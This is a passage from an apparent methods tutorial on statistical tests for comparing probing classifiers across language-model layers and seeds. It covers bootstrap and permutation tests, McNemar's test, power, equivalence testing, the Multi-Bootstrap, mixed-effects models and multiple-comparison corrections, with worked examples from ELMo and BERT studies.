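A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the gap. The researcher draws 1,000 sentences at random, with replacement, from her 1,000 and calculates the difference in accuracy between the two probes on that sample. She repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. In the example it runs from about −0.8 to +1.8 points. If she drew a separate sample for each layer, she would lose the pairing, and the interval would be more than twice as wide.

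A paired permutation test gives a p-value. If the layer makes no difference, the labels "layer 7" and "layer 8" are interchangeable. The researcher therefore swaps the two probes' predictions on each sentence with probability one half, recalculates the gap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one. For accuracy, swapping matters only on the 43 sentences that only one probe got right, so this is the exact version of McNemar's test.

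Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, since the formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for macro-F1 or AUROC, which are not averages over items. If the items come in groups, such as words in sentences, both methods should treat each group as a unit.

### The ELMo layers again

When Voita and Titov probed ELMo, the layer 1 probe got about 96 more of the 56,684 test words right than the layer 2 probe with seed 1, but about 57 fewer with seed 0. The accuracies don't determine the share of words that exactly one probe got right. With seed 1, the error rates were 2.52% and 2.69%, so that share could be anywhere from 0.17% to 5.21%. If it was 2%, or 1,134 words, then *z* = 96/√1,134 = 2.9 and the p-value is 0.004.

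| Assumed share of words that only one probe got right | *z*, seed 1 (layer 1 ahead) | *z*, seed 0 (layer 2 ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 2% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Layer 1's lead with seed 1 is significant for any share below about 4.3%. Below about 1.5%, the seeds would give significant results in opposite directions. (These figures treat words as independent. A correlation of 0.05 between the differences within a sentence would reduce 2.9 to about 2.0.)

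The two results could both be correct. McNemar's test compares two fitted probes, and the layer-1 probe may well be better on all such text with seed 1, and the layer-2 probe with seed 0. Dietterich warns that the test does not measure variation from the training set or from the randomness of training, and recommends it only when both are small.

Layer 2's accuracy differed by 0.17 points between the two seeds, as much as the two layers differed with seed 1. If the two layer-2 probes also disagreed on 2% of the words, McNemar's test would find a significant difference between them, even though both were trained on the same layer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In a probing study, the researcher could compare pairs of seeds on one layer. If well over 5% of those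 comparisons are significant, a significant gap between two layers is weak evidence that the layers themselves differ.

In Dietterich's simulations, McNemar's test was the only one of five tests with an acceptable false positive rate for algorithms that can be run only once. For algorithms that can be run ten times, which includes most probes, he recommends randomly splitting the data in half five times, and each time training on each half and testing on the other. This directly measures how much the results vary with the choice of training set.

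### How many test items a small gap needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. For McNemar's test it depends on the number of items *n*, the true gap *g* and the share *q* of items that only one of the two probes gets right. The expected *z* score is about *g*√(*n*/*q*). For 80% power, the usual target, this must be 2.80: the threshold of 1.96 plus 0.84, because a standard normal variable exceeds −0.84 in 80% of cases. Solving for *n* gives

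$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,q}{g^2}$$

| True gap | *q* = 2% | *q* = 5% | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 39,000 | 98,000 | 196,000 |
| 0.5 points | 6,300 | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| 1 point | 1,600 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 2 points | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. In the tense example, where *q* is 4.3%, detecting a true gap of half a percentage point would require about 13,500 sentences. With 1,000 sentences, the power is only about 12%.

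Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation. The analyst assumes an accuracy gap and an agreement rate, which together determine how often each model alone is right. She then generates thousands of artificial test sets, runs McNemar's test on each, and counts how often the result is significant in the correct direction. For a gap of 2 points and 90% agreement, they found a power of about 0.25 with 500 items and nearly 0.8 with 2,000, close to the formula's values.

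Low power also makes the significant results misleading. In their example with 500 items, the significant gaps were on average 1.9 times as large as the true one. In the tense example, a gap must reach 1.3 points to be significant. If the true gap is 0.5 points, every significant gap is therefore at least 2.6 times as large as the true one, and about 3% of the significant results would favour the wrong layer.

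The researcher can estimate *q* from validation data before looking at the test set. Card and colleagues compared 144 systems submitted to a question-answering benchmark and found a correlation of 0.99 between pairwise agreement on validation data and on test data. They also found that many benchmarks were too small to detect the differences people wanted to measure. On a sentiment test with 1,821 sentences, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 points for 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points.

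A power calculation needs an accuracy gap that the researcher chose in advance, such as the smallest one that would matter. Power calculated from the observed gap adds no information beyond the p-value, which determines it. For example, a result exactly at the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%.

### Planning from a pilot study

The formula above covers test items but not training data. Zhu and colleagues tried to estimate both from a small pilot study. Their procedure has four steps:

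1. Run both probing configurations on the pilot data and record the two accuracies.
2. If the gap is very small, such as 0.5 points, check whether there is any real difference at all. If there is none, the comparison has "collapsed" and more data will not help.
3. Otherwise, insert half the gap into a generalisation bound and solve for the number of training examples.
4. Add a validation set and a test set, each a quarter the size of the training set in their experiments.

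A generalisation bound limits how much worse a classifier trained on *n* examples can be than the best one of its kind. Zhu and colleagues use this one:

$$P\left(|R(\hat f)-R(f_*)|>\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon)}{n}}\right)<\varepsilon$$

Here *R* is accuracy, *f̂* is the probe that does best on the training data, *f*\* is the probe that does best on the whole population, |*F*| is the number of different probes that training could produce, and ε is the accepted risk of failure, set to 10⁻⁸. If each layer's probe accuracy differs from the best possible for that layer by no more than half the gap between the two layers, their order can't reverse.

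The difficulty is calculating |*F*|, the number of possible probes. A logistic regression on *D* activations has *D* + 1 weights, and a weight stored in 32 bits can take 2³² values. Zhu and colleagues multiply these numbers to get 2³² × (*D* + 1). But each combination of weights is a separate probe, so the correct number is (2³²)^(*D*+1), or 2^(32(*D*+1)).

For an encoder with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 training examples, Zhu and colleagues calculate that the probe's accuracy is almost certainly within 0.039 of the best possible. Correcting the count raises this bound to 1.67, which guarantees nothing because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the correction makes every recommended training set about 356 times as large, so one recommendation rises from 22,263 examples to 7.9 million.

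The published recommendations are therefore a rule of thumb without a theoretical guarantee. For BERT, the rule is about 384 divided by the square of the gap. Zhu and colleagues checked their recommendations with Card and colleagues' simulation method, using five probe seeds and SentEval subsets of different sizes.

| Comparison | Task | Training examples at which power reached 0.8 | Training examples recommended |
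|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a BERT trained further on scrambled text | Swapped words | 1,024 or fewer | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and GloVe (fixed word vectors) | Tense | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| Logistic regression and a probe with one hidden layer, both on BERT | Sentence length | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |

The recommended numbers of training examples were always sufficient, but mainly because they were so large. They also varied a lot between pilot studies, because they are inversely proportional to the square of the measured gap. For BERT and GloVe, one pilot measured a gap of 0.9 points and another 3.2 points, so the recommendation fell from 4.6 million examples to about 374,000. For a gap of half a point, the recommendation is 15 million.

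The simulations are more useful than the bound. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to GloVe's sentence vectors and tested whether a tense probe did worse on the noisy version. A test set of 1,024 examples was enough for 80% power when the noise variance was 0.1, but it took up to 16,384 when the variance was 0.03. A researcher comparing neighbouring layers can estimate *q* and use the power formula for the test set instead of the bound. She can check whether she has enough training data by adding more and seeing if the gap between the layers still changes.

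On the swapped-words task, Zhu and colleagues also compared logistic regression with a probe that has a hidden layer. Power stayed below 0.8 even with 16,384 test items, and they concluded that the comparison had collapsed. But the average gap was 1.3 points, and a steady gap of that size would give 80% power with that many items even if exactly one of the two probes was right on a third of them. Perhaps the gap varied greatly between seeds, or the simulations used only a small part of the test set. Low power doesn't show that two probes are equally accurate.

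### Showing that two layers are practically equal

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. In the tense example, the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +1.8 points, so layer 8 could be almost a point worse than layer 7 or nearly two points better.

Greenland and colleagues point out that a non-significant result is not in itself evidence of equality, even when the test has high power. Suppose a test has 90% power to detect a gap of 3.24 standard errors, and the observed gap is 1.75 standard errors. The p-value is 0.08, which is not significant, but the data fit a gap of 3.24 standard errors better than a gap of zero, because 1.75 is closer to 3.24.

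An equivalence test can show that any difference between two layers is smaller than a stated margin Δ, although no finite sample can show that the difference is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that layer 8 is better by Δ or more, and the other of the hypothesis that it is worse by Δ or more. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she can conclude that the layers are equivalent within the margin.

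Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end. In the tense example, it runs from −0.6 to +1.6 points, so the study establishes neither a difference between the layers nor equivalence, even within one point. If the layers were equally accurate, the researcher would need about 14,700 sentences for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within half a point, slightly more than she would need to detect a half-point gap.

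The choice of margin needs a reason, and Tomek and colleagues suggest basing it on the smallest difference that would still support the theory. A claim that a property peaks sharply at layer 8 might require a lead of two points over layer 7, while a claim that the property builds up gradually could hold with much smaller differences between layers. The margin needs to be chosen before seeing the interval, because otherwise a researcher can always make it wide enough to contain the interval.

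A difference can be significant and still fall within the margin. If exactly one of the two ELMo probes was right on 2% of the words, the 90% interval for layer 1's lead runs from 0.07 to 0.27 points with seed 1 and from −0.20 to 0.00 with seed 0. The ranking of the layers flips between seeds, but both intervals lie within half a point of zero, so the fitted probes are equivalent by that standard with either seed. Half a point is a generous margin, however, because the probes get only about 2.5% of the words wrong, and the margin is a fifth of that. With a margin of 0.1 points, the test would not show equivalence for either seed.

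## Combining seeds and test items in one confidence interval

McNemar's test compares two fitted probes on one checkpoint. To show that BERT's training procedure tends to make tense more accessible in layer 8 than in layer 7, a researcher needs several pretrained networks. Her confidence interval has to account for variation across both pretraining seeds and test items.

### Why the results are not independent

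Suppose a researcher probes layer 8 of 25 checkpoints on the same 1,000 sentences, and 85% of the 25,000 answers are right. The binomial formula with *n* = 25,000 gives a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, which is far too small. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but a hard sentence tends to be hard for all 25 probes, and a good checkpoint has an advantage on all 1,000 sentences.

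Let *a_si* be 1 if the probe on checkpoint *s* gets item *i* right and 0 otherwise, and write

$$a_{si}=\mu+u_s+v_i+e_{si}$$

Here *u_s* is the checkpoint's advantage, *v_i* is the easiness of the item, and *e_si* is whatever is particular to that checkpoint on that item. With *S* checkpoints and *n* items, the average has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar a)=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Sn}$$

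The binomial calculation divides all three variances by *Sn*, which is correct only for the last. If accuracy varies across checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the variance between sentences is 0.08 out of a total of 0.1275, the true standard error is 0.93 points, four times the binomial figure.

An ordinary bootstrap that resamples the 25,000 answers one by one has the same flaw. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) calculated how large the error is for film ratings, where customers correspond to checkpoints and films to items. In a Netflix dataset of 100 million ratings, resampling single ratings would understate the customers' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 646 and the films' contribution by a factor of about 56,000.

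Repeated splits create the same problem. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) compares two ways of describing a pair of odour mixtures to a model that predicts how similar they smell. Five training seeds on five fixed splits gave 25 scores for each description, and the paper warns against treating them as results from 25 independent datasets. The ranking of the two descriptions changed from seed to seed, and the average correlation between predictions and human judgements differed by only 0.0002.

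### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues published a bootstrap for this situation together with their 25 BERT checkpoints. It estimates the average performance over all possible pretraining seeds and test items by the average over those in the study:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{Sn}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{si}$$

Here *a_si* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but another score for each item, such as the log-likelihood, can take its place. The procedure has five steps:

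1. Put the results in a table with one row per test item and one column per pretraining seed. If each checkpoint has several probes, average their results within each cell.
2. Draw *S* columns at random with replacement. With 25 seeds, about nine will be missing from a typical draw and others will appear two or three times.
3. Draw *n* rows with replacement, using the same rows for every column.
4. Recompute the average from the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet.
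5. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 resamples). The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval.

Probe seeds are nested within checkpoints, since the fifth probe on one checkpoint is unrelated to the fifth probe on another. Sellam and colleagues therefore average over probe seeds instead of resampling them. This still accounts for the noise from probe training, because some of it remains in each checkpoint's average and adds to the spread between checkpoints.

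Sellam and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of seeds and items grow in a fixed proportion, the differences between the resampled averages and *θ̂* approach the same normal distribution as the difference between *θ̂* and the true value. The proof assumes that scores for single items have finite variance, which is always true when answers are marked right or wrong. It gives no error bound for any particular number of seeds and covers only scores that are averages over items, though they conjecture that the method also works for AUROC and similar measures. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that resampling rows and columns is valid for a wide class of smooth statistics.

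Owen had analysed the same resampling of rows and columns and showed that it is too cautious. It gets the variances from rows and columns about right but counts the interaction σ_e² three times. In the example with 25 checkpoints, this makes the standard error only slightly too large, at about 0.95 points instead of 0.93. If the interaction dominates, the standard error can be up to √3 ≈ 1.7 times too large. The interaction is more likely to dominate when comparing two layers, because much of the difference between easy and hard sentences cancels. Owen cites an earlier proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for such tables. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to three or more crossed factors, which would be needed if the researcher also trained every checkpoint's probe on the same ten training sets.

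### Fixed baselines, paired and unpaired seeds

How to resample depends on what is being compared. If the baseline is a single number, such as human accuracy or the score of one released network, the researcher treats it as fixed and resamples only the other side of the comparison. Sellam and colleagues did this when they compared their checkpoints with the original BERT on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. The 95% confidence interval for the new checkpoints' advantage was 1.9 to 2.9 points. This shows that the new training procedure beats that one checkpoint on average, but not that it beats the original procedure, because the original procedure's variance can't be estimated from one run.

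In a paired design, both conditions exist for every pretraining seed. The researcher uses the same drawn seeds and items for both and records the difference each time:

$$\hat\delta^*=\hat\theta_{8}^*-\hat\theta_{7}^*$$

Comparing layers 7 and 8 of the same networks is a paired design, because every checkpoint has both layers. She can equally well bootstrap a single table of differences, with 1 where only the layer-8 probe was right, −1 where only the layer-7 probe was right, and 0 elsewhere.

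Pairing greatly reduces the standard error if checkpoints with high probe accuracy at one layer also tend to have high accuracy at the other. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across checkpoints at each layer, with a correlation of 0.9 between the layers. The difference in accuracy between the layers then has a standard deviation of 0.45 points. With 25 checkpoints, the pretraining seeds contribute 0.09 points to the standard error of that difference. With a separate set of 25 checkpoints for each layer, they would contribute 0.28 points.

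The unpaired design is for networks that have no counterpart in the other group, such as when the two groups have different architectures. The researcher draws seeds separately for each group but tests both groups on the same items. This design assumes that the seeds' effects in the two groups are uncorrelated. If they are positively correlated, the confidence interval will be wider than necessary.

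### Two tests of gender bias

Sellam and colleagues applied both designs to the gender bias of their coreference classifiers, again measured by the bias correlation. They tried to reduce the bias by training BERT on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns.

First they trained each of the 25 checkpoints for 50,000 more steps on the altered text. This narrowed the range across checkpoints from 0.1–0.7 to 0.0–0.4. The ranges overlap, but most checkpoints improved on their own earlier scores. The paired test gave an average change of −0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261, with *p* = 0.001. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the change has the wrong sign, here one in 1,000. It is one-sided, and a two-sided test would double it. Accuracy hardly changed (−0.004, *p* = 0.210).

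They resampled the 60 occupations for bias and the 720 sentences for accuracy. Each occupation appears in several sentences, so treating the sentences as independent may make the accuracy test too sensitive, but they found no significant difference in accuracy anyway.

The paper then compares 25 new networks, pretrained from scratch on the altered text, with the 25 that had only received extra training. The two sets of networks don't correspond one-to-one, so the test was unpaired. The paper also shows what happens if the analyst resamples only the seeds or only the test items.

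| What the bootstrap resampled | Change in bias correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Checkpoints only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Someone who resampled only the checkpoints would have reported a clear benefit from training on the altered text from the start. That benefit holds for these 60 occupations but could disappear with a different set.

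The p-value of 0.132 may be a little too high. If the estimates are roughly normal, the two lower rows correspond to standard errors of 0.027 and 0.041, which combine to a standard error of 0.050 and give a p-value of about 0.10. The joint bootstrap counts the interaction between checkpoints and occupations three times, which probably explains part of the difference. But adding variation between checkpoints can't make the result more certain than it is with the checkpoints fixed, so the correct p-value is unlikely to be much below 0.053.

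### Three to five seeds

Few groups have 25 checkpoints, and with only three the bootstrap fails badly. If the test set is so large that only the seeds matter, one resample in 27 (3.7%) draws the lowest of the three differences three times, and another one in 27 draws the highest three times. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest difference to the highest and excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. If the two layers are equally good on average and the differences are distributed symmetrically, this happens 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

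Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives two reasons why bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. The resampled averages vary too little, by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*), where *n* is the sample size. Also, unlike a Student's *t* interval, the bootstrap interval makes no allowance for a poorly estimated standard deviation. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval misses the true mean of a normal distribution. The rates for five or more seeds follow from his figures.

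| Seeds | Intervals that miss the true value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 40 | 6% |

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, encountered this problem when they compared two groups of five runs of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both the bootstrap and a *t*-test showed a significant difference. When they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time with small groups instead of the intended 5%. They recommend at least 20 runs for the bootstrap, and prefer Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances.

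Sellam and colleagues used the Multi-Bootstrap with only five seeds to test whether two million pretraining steps are better than one million. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4% (*p* < 0.001), while the changes on two other tasks were +1.1 points (*p* = 0.141) and −0.1 points (*p* = 0.564). Five seeds can't support a p-value as low as 0.001 without further assumptions. If longer training made no difference on average, each seed's change would be as likely to be positive as negative, and all five would be positive one time in 32. An exact test based on flipping the signs therefore can't produce a p-value below 0.03 one-sided or 0.06 two-sided. The improvement on MNLI may well be real, but the evidence that it extends to new seeds is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

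With so few checkpoints, a *t*-interval is safer. The researcher calculates one difference per checkpoint and multiplies the standard error of their mean by 2.78 for five checkpoints or 4.30 for three. If all checkpoints share the same test items, this interval accounts only for variation between seeds, so she has to add the variance from the items.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the variances separately and combines them. For the table of differences between layers 8 and 7, it is

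$$d_{si}=\delta+u_s+v_i+e_{si}$$

The average gap δ is a fixed effect, a single unknown number. The other three terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions. The software estimates their variances and calculates the standard error of δ from them, using the same formula as for *ā* above.

Hagmann and colleagues test such effects with a likelihood ratio test. They fit the model once with the effect of interest set to zero and once with it estimated from the data, then check how much better the second version fits. With one extra parameter, the difference is significant at the 5% level if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84. Unlike a simple average, the model can also include properties of the items, such as sentence length, so an analyst could test whether layer 8 leads only on long sentences.

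Their model for comparing two systems has a random effect for each sentence but none for each training run. For a claim about pretraining, that would be a mistake, because chance differences between checkpoints affect all the results from a given checkpoint. Suppose the true accuracy gap between probes on two layers has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across five checkpoints, the test set has 10,000 sentences, and exactly one of the two probes is right on 4.3% of them. If no sentence systematically favours one layer, the standard error of the average gap is 0.09 points without a checkpoint term and 0.20 with one. A gap of 0.25 points would be significant only if the checkpoint term were left out.

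Analysts can easily make the same mistake when they fit the original right and wrong answers instead of the differences. A random intercept for each checkpoint lets overall accuracy vary between checkpoints, but assumes that the gap between the layers is the same in all of them. The model also needs a random slope to let that gap vary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives code with random intercepts only and advises adding slopes where the condition varies within a unit, as layers do within a checkpoint. In a meta-analysis of automatic grading, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that models with only random intercepts could lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

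Mixed-effects models handle missing runs better than the bootstrap does, and they also handle few seeds better if the software adjusts the degrees of freedom. The workflow paper uses Satterthwaite's adjustment, which restores the multiplier of about 2.78 when there are five checkpoints and little noise from other sources. But five checkpoints give a poor estimate of σ_u² whatever the adjustment. Like the bootstrap, the plain likelihood-ratio test is less accurate with few seeds, because its threshold of 3.84 is accurate only for large samples.

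The estimated variances also help in planning a larger study. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared agents with and without memory in small grid worlds. He trained both kinds with the same 30 seeds, tested every agent on the same 64 maps, and replayed each test three times with new random actions. From the variances, he calculated that about ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. If he recorded only whether each agent had "acquired" the task, he would need about 100 seeds, because 76% of the variance in that yes-or-no measure came from randomness in the test episodes. Defining onset by a threshold on probe accuracy probably discards information in the same way.

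For two layers, the number of checkpoints needed is about 7.85 times the variance of the gap across checkpoints divided by the square of the gap to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points and a true gap of 0.5, this gives 7.85 × 0.16/0.25 = 5.0. The formula assumes the variance is known. A *t*-test, which estimates the variance from the data, needs about eight checkpoints, even when sampling error from the items is negligible.

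### How to spend a fixed budget

Suppose accuracy at one layer has a standard deviation of 1.0 point between pretrained models and 0.3 points between probe seeds on the same model, and the test set adds a standard error of 0.5 points, which takes about 5,100 sentences at 85% accuracy. If all models share the test set and the interaction is negligible, the standard error of the mean is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{n_M}+\frac{0.3^2}{n_M n_P}+0.5^2}$$

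where *n_M* is the number of models and *n_P* the number of probes on each.

| Models | Probes per model | Test sentences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5,100 | 1.16 points |
| 1 | 25 | 5,100 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1 | 5,100 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 5,100 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 1 | 5,100 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 5 | 20,400 | 0.52 |

Training 25 probes on one model is hardly better than training one probe. Spreading the 25 probes over five models reduces the standard error from 1.12 to 0.67 points, and spreading them over 25 models reduces it to 0.54. With 25 models, the test set is the main source of error. Starting from five models, quadrupling the number of test sentences would reduce the standard error slightly more than adding 20 models.

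If the models don't exist yet, their cost matters too. When adding a model costs *c_M* and adding a probe costs *c_P*, the most efficient number of probes per model is

$$n_P=\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_M}\sqrt{\frac{c_M}{c_P}}$$

The standard deviations above justify three probes per model when adding a model takes 100 times as much compute as adding a probe. For published checkpoints, where the main extra work is computing the activations, one or two probes are usually enough.

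As Bouthillier and colleagues point out, the variance formula for repeated splits of the same data holds for any runs that share something fixed. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρ times the variance of a single run, so any number of such runs is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent runs. In the budget example, two probes on the same model and test set have a correlation of 1.25/1.34 = 0.93, so an unlimited number of probe seeds is equivalent to about 1.07 independent runs.

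Their experiments with full networks showed the same effect. Varying only the starting weights over 100 runs gave at best the precision of two independent repetitions. Varying the data split and every other source of randomness except the choice of settings gave the precision of 2 to 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task, with no extra computation. A researcher who trains ten probes anyway should therefore give each a new training sample as well as a new seed.

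An interval for the mean also differs from a range for single runs. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends bootstrapping the test items separately for each seed and pooling all the resulting scores into one interval. The pooled scores vary as much as the score of one new run on a new test set would. In the budget example with one probe per model, their standard deviation would stay near 1.16 points however many models the researcher trained. The pooled interval suits someone who will train and use a single model, but it is much too wide for an average over seeds.

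### Fifty reruns of one probe

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, asked whether the length (norm) of a sentence vector carries linguistic information in addition to its direction. They used ten tasks from SentEval, a probe with one hidden layer, and vectors from one BERT checkpoint and one set of GloVe vectors. To remove the information in the direction, they replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. To remove the information in both, they randomised the length too.

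They trained every probe 50 times, using a new probe seed each time and new noise if the experiment involved noise, and reported the mean AUROC with a 99% confidence interval. They called a difference significant if the two intervals did not overlap. This rule is strict for independent reruns, because the means must differ by about 3.7 standard errors of the difference.

On BERT, the probe for swapped words scored 0.938 on the original vectors, 0.556 when only their norm was intact, and 0.497 when both norm and direction were random. The gap between 0.556 and 0.497 is good evidence that the norm of this checkpoint's vectors carries some information about word order. Tasks with much smaller gaps also have intervals that don't overlap. The probe for sentence length scored 0.5047 ± 0.0008 with random directions and 0.4997 ± 0.0008 when the norms were random too, but Klubička and Kelleher don't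 list sentence length among the properties that BERT stores in the norm.

The intervals are narrow because they cover only the reruns. For tense, the probe on BERT's original vectors scored an AUROC of 0.9135 ± 0.0008. SentEval's test set has 10,000 sentences, and a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.003 for a sample of that size. The resulting 99% interval is ±0.008, ten times as wide as the published one. With 200 reruns, the published interval would shrink to about ±0.0004, but the uncertainty from the sentences would stay the same. Comparing two versions of the same vectors would partly cancel that uncertainty, but the comparison requires a paired analysis of the individual sentences.

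The 50 reruns also can't show whether another pretraining run would store the same information in the norm. Klubička and Kelleher acknowledge that their findings may hold only for the datasets and models they used, yet they conclude that BERT in general "primarily uses the norm to store contextual incongruity information". The 25 MultiBERTs would allow a direct test. For each checkpoint, a researcher could compare probes on vectors with random directions to probes on vectors with random directions and lengths, average over a few noise draws, and resample checkpoints and sentences together. With two draws per checkpoint, this would take 50 probes per condition, as many as the existing reruns.

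## Comparing many layers and choosing the best one

The tests so far compare two layers that the researcher chose in advance. In practice, researchers usually probe every layer and report where accuracy peaks. This involves many comparisons at once, and the layer with the highest score is also the one whose score is most likely to have been raised by chance.

### Counting the tests

BERT-Base has 12 layers, which form 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs. If all the layers are equally good, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. For 66 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

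$$1-0.95^{66}=0.97$$

This probability is the family-wise error rate, where the "family" is the whole set of tests. A network with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, and on average about 25 of them would look significant by chance.

The 66 tests are not independent, because each layer appears in 11 of them. If the 12 accuracies have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.72, which is lower than the 0.97 for independent tests but still far above 0.05.

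A researcher who chooses a single comparison before seeing the data doesn't need to correct for testing many layers. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark during training, does this by testing one number specified in advance.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose a researcher planned to compare layer 8 with six other layers. The table lists her six p-values in order, with the threshold for each under three common corrections.

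| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.014 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.022 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Without a correction, five of the six differences would be significant.

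Bonferroni's correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose *k* of the layers are no different from layer 8. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least *k* p-values remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/*k*. A false positive therefore requires at least one of these layers' *k* p-values to fall below 0.05/*k*, which happens at most 5% of the time.

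Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a less strict target in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. If *R* results are significant and *V* of them are false positives, the false discovery rate is the average of *V*/*R* over repetitions of the study, counting the ratio as zero when *R* is zero. Their procedure starts with the largest p-value and moves down until it reaches a p-value no greater than its limit, which is 0.05 × *i*/*m* for the *i*th smallest of *m* p-values. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. They proved that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% for independent tests, but comparisons that share a layer are not independent. A stricter version that divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m* works under any dependence, though for 66 tests its limits are 4.8 times smaller.

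Their example was a trial of a heart-attack treatment with 15 outcomes, nine of which had p-values below 0.05. Three remained significant after Bonferroni's correction. After their correction, those three and a fourth, the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095), were significant.

Which error rate to control depends on the claim. Benjamini and Hochberg consider the family-wise rate important when one wrong result would make the conclusion wrong, such as when one of several new treatments will be chosen from those that beat the standard. Choosing the best layer is similar. Controlling the false discovery rate is enough for a claim like "tense is easier to read from most of the upper layers", which can hold despite a few errors. It is not enough for a claim about one particular layer, a limitation that *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* points out for single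 locations in brain scans.

Recent studies of language models use both kinds of correction. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They tested on four tasks whether asking the model about the property adds more information in larger models. After Holm's correction, all four p-values were 0.018 or lower. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across layers and counted each seed as one observation.

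A correction for multiple tests covers only the tests the analyst includes in it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compares every pair of layers in two language models by how well they predict activity in 416 brain regions. It corrects across the regions, but separately for each pair of layers. Even if no two layers differed, each pair would have up to a 5% chance of producing at least one significant region, so with many pairs, a few would probably produce one.

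### The largest of many correlated statistics

Neighbouring layers usually get the same sentences right and wrong, so testing 12 layers gives fewer than 12 independent chances of a false positive. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections don't account for this, so they are stricter than necessary. A permutation test can account for the correlation by using only the largest statistic across layers from each shuffle.

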